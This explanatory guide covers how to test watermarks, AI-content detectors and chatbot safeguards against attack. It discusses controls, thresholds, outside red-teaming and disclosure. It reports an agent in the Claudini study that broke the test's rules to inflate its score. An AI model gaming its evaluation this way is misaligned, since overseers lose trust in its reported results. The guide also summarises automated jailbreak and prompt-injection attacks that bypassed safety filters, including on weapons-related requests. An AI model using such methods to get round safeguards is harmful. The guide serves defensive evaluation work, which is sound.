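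Software can search the remaining combinations. *ProxyEraseAgent* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated search for a suitable sequence succeeded against 11 image watermarks in 94.8% of cases, compared with 61.6% for a standard noise-removal filter. An attack counted as successful if at least a tenth of the watermark's bits came out wrong and the picture stayed close to the original. But a detector could still recognize a 100-bit watermark with 90 bits correct, since an unmarked picture would practically never match that many by chance. The 94.8% therefore measures how often the hidden message was damaged, and the share of watermarks that became undetectable may be lower.

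Testers should update the list of AI models for every test and allow for attackers who try more than once. If an edit works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Repeated attempts on one picture are rarely independent, so testers should make the attempts and count the results. Keeping only the best attempt is realistic only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which a forger can do but someone removing a watermark usually can't.

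When testers compare several edits, Carlini and colleagues recommend finding the most damaging one for each item before averaging:

survival rate = (1/N) Σₓ minₐ s(a(x))

Here N is the number of items, x is an item and a is an edit. The score s is 1 if the defense still works after the edit and 0 if it fails. Suppose blur defeats a watermark in half the pictures and cropping defeats it in the other half. The average survival rate is 50% for each edit, but it falls to zero against someone who can choose which edit to apply to each picture.

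If the test compares protected pictures with unprotected ones, both need the same number of attempts, because choosing the best of several attempts raises the score by itself.

### Controls

Testers who edit AI-made items should edit the human-made ones in the same way. When Shill and Nandi translated AI texts into another language and back, the AUROC of the detector RADAR appeared to improve from 0.921 to 0.956. When they translated the human texts as well, the AUROC fell to 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of those human texts. For image protections, the equivalent control is to edit unprotected pictures too.

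All files should also have the same format and compression settings before the test begins. Zhou and Wang recommend this for every test of an image detector, and suggest also reporting the original results if the two sets differ. Starting from uncompressed photographs would be better still.

They also recommend reporting results separately for each image generator, because an overall figure can hide a failure on one of them. One method they tested had an overall AUROC of 0.692, but its AUROC was 0.931 for BigGAN and only 0.408, worse than chance, for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

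Testers should fix the threshold before they make any edits, as Shill and Nandi did. Their thresholds, which targeted a 1% false-positive rate, flagged 1.1% of held-out human texts in one collection and 0.9% in the other. Verifying a very low false-positive rate takes more data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 human-made items with no false alarms.

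Testers also have to judge whether the edited item is still useful. Software can check whether a paraphrase kept the original's numbers, but Hönig's team considered automatic scores unreliable for artistic style and had people judge it instead, collecting 15,000 judgments for their main comparison.

Nasr and colleagues found that an attack can fool both the defense and the automatic grader that scores the chatbot's answers, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

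### An invented detector

Suppose a company tests an image detector on 1,000 AI images and 1,000 real photographs. It sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of the photographs, and the detector catches 95% of the AI images. The company then resaves the files as JPEGs.

| Test | AI images caught | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95% | 1% |
| Only the AI images resaved | 70% | 1% |
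| Everything resaved, same threshold | 70% | 12% |
| Everything resaved, threshold raised | 35% | 1% |

When AI images and photographs both pass through the same platform, the detector catches 70% of the AI images and wrongly flags 12% of the photographs. A one-sided test, which resaves only the AI images, would give the same 70% detection rate but a false-positive rate of only 1%, because its photographs haven't been resaved.

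Suppose the platform receives 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are AI-made. Based on the one-sided result, it would expect 700 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 89% of the flagged pictures would be AI-made. It would actually get 1,080 wrong flags along with the 700 correct ones, so only 39% of the flagged pictures would be AI-made.

Raising the threshold brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but more AI images go undetected. The company has to measure how many more, because the first three rows aren't enough to calculate it. The 35% in the last row is one possible result.

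The original 95% detection rate may also be wrong. If the photographs were JPEGs and the AI images were PNGs, the detector may have been recognizing file formats. The company should process every file the same way and repeat the first test. If the detector then catches only 72% of the AI images, resaving caused little of the earlier drop.

### Checking that an attack can succeed

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a test for whether an attack failed because it was too weak. The tester plants a weakness in a copy of the defense and checks whether the attack finds it.

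To check an attack on an image classifier, testers keep everything except the last layer, which turns the classifier's measurements into a label. They make many noisy copies of a test picture, some with little noise and the others with as much as the defense claim allows. They then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it does so perfectly, at least one picture within the permitted noise must get a different label from the original, so a competent attack should find one.

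The check also includes testing the altered classifier with random noise. If the noise finds the planted weakness about as often as the attack does, the weakness was too easy to find and the check proves little.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this check to the published evaluations of 13 defenses, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two with stronger attacks. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because an attack can find the planted weakness and still miss a real one.

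The check is built for classifiers, but it can be adapted to other defenses. A watermark developer could embed a mark so faint that a certain edit should erase it. If the mark is still readable afterward, the edit's settings are probably wrong. Another version, suggested by Carlini and colleagues, is to try a new attack on defenses that others have already broken.

### Letting outsiders attack

Random tests are poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw, but someone who looks for it deliberately might find it quickly.

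Developers should therefore try to break their own defense. Nasr and colleagues advise them to do some of this by hand, since nobody knows the defense better. They also recommend giving outside testers full details of how it works. Outsiders have less reason to stop once an attack fails. For image watermarks, an easy first test is to add a second watermark. Bulychev and colleagues offer this as a reproducible stress test to run before release.

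To test a defense, outsiders need a version they can run, and published code often doesn't work. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers on varied classifier defenses with public code, but got the code working for only 46. Most of the others still failed after a few hours of effort, often because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. This makes the papers hard to check, though the team stresses that it doesn't make them wrong.

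When Athalye's team re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. A developer can save outsiders most of that work by releasing the trained model, a list of required software and a single command that runs the whole defense. If releasing the code would put users at risk, controlled access is the next best option. Hönig's team tested Glaze through its public Windows program because the developers couldn't share the code. This access was enough to reveal a failure, but it would have made a more tailored attack harder.

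### AI agents as attackers

AI agents can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well they break defenses for image classifiers. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 pictures and must alter the pictures within a set limit so that the classifier mislabels them. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half the original level.

In the version from March 2025, the best agent broke 11 of 51 defenses from research papers. Another broke 18 of 24 simplified versions that Google had written as exercises, but did worse on the research code. Agents often got stuck before they could start the attack. The best agent got 31 of the 51 defenses running in the form it needed and could calculate gradients for only 22. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of a popular software library.

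*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported higher figures in the version published later that year, with its strongest combination of agents breaking 37% of the research defenses and 87% of the exercises. The agents used models that are now well out of date, so the results understate what a developer could do today.

*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the more open task of inventing better attack methods for language models. The agents started with 33 published methods and a program that scored each new attempt. Against a safety filter released by OpenAI, their best method succeeded on 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, their best method succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best earlier one reached 82%.

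The agents mostly recombined known ideas and did much worse without the collection of earlier methods. They also needed supervision. In one run, an agent that had run out of improvements began breaking the test's rules to raise its score. Its methods then did no better on requests it hadn't seen, so testers should keep some requests hidden from the agent.

*Claudini* proposes requiring every new defense to survive attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable minimum for a filter claimed to stop skilled attackers who can download it, but too strict for a watermark claimed only to survive an upload. These attacks also require access to the model's inner workings, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

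*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive prompt injections, points out that tests requiring such access can't cover commercial models. In its results, the most robust defenses were built into the software around a model rather than based on special prompts, extra training or filters. Adaptive tests can therefore identify better defenses as well as reject bad ones.

### Costs and who should pay

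Automated attacks are cheap. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, and a machine with one graphics processor took 24 to 56 hours to get through all 75 defenses. Compressing or resizing a few thousand pictures costs even less. Hiring human judges, native speakers and skilled attackers is the expensive part of testing.

The developer should pay for testing the defense against the standard edits and for running the controls, because anyone who can build a defense can afford these tests. It is harder to say who should pay for an attack by outside testers. A company that sells a detector or advertises a watermark can reasonably pay for one, since it benefits when people believe the claim. It should agree beforehand that the testers may publish whatever they find, because otherwise it could withhold bad results.

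If conferences required an outside attack for every paper, they would favor wealthy laboratories, because a small university group may not be able to hire anyone to carry one out. It would be fairer to match the test to the claim, so that a group that promises only resistance to ordinary sharing needs to test only that. Because millions of people rely on free tools such as Glaze, a research funder or public body would be more suitable than the developers to pay for testing them.

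### Telling the people affected

Hönig's team told developers about the failure before publishing it, which is common practice in computer security because it gives developers time to prepare a fix. With image protections, however, people go on posting pictures during the delay with a protection that the testers already know how to remove, and no later update will reach those copies. Hönig and colleagues add that their methods used tools that existed when the protections first came out, so forgers may already have been using them. Both points favor a short delay with a fixed end, followed by a notice to users as well as developers. The notice should include the affected versions, the kind of edit, how often it worked, and a warning that reprocessing a picture won't protect copies already online.

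Researchers also have to decide how much to reveal. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their results would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would keep building defenses that only appear to work. *Claudini* goes further and argues that silence helps only attackers, who would find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong, because a ready-made attack program also helps people who could never have found the flaw themselves. Researchers can publish the failure rate immediately and at first share the working attack only with vetted testers, though other scientists then have to wait to check the result.

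### What a pass allows a developer to claim

According to Nasr and colleagues, a test can at most fail to show that a defense is broken. After a defense passes, its developer can honestly report only which attempts to break it failed, how strong they were and when they were made.

For the invented detector, the claim might read: "In November 2026 we tested version 1 on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from four named AI models. After we resaved every file as a JPEG at quality 75, the detector caught 35% of the AI images and flagged 1% of the photographs. We did not test screenshots, or images that another AI model had redrawn." This sounds less impressive than "robust to compression", but a platform can use it to decide whether the detector is good enough, and anyone with access can check it.

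A claim that a defense resists deliberate attacks should also state how hard people tried to break it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker compares chatbot safeguards by how long the team took to break them. The speaker admits that this measure is rough; it depends on the attackers' skill and tools. Still, a claim such as "three outside specialists with the full code found no way through in ten working days" is much more informative than "resists adaptive attacks".

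Some parts of a claim go out of date faster than others. A watermark that survives JPEG compression at quality 75 will still survive it in five years, because the watermark and the compression will be the same. A claim about off-the-shelf AI models may be wrong as soon as a better model appears, and a detector's results may not apply to images from newer generators. The developer should repeat those tests when major new models come out, and withdraw the claim if the defense no longer passes.
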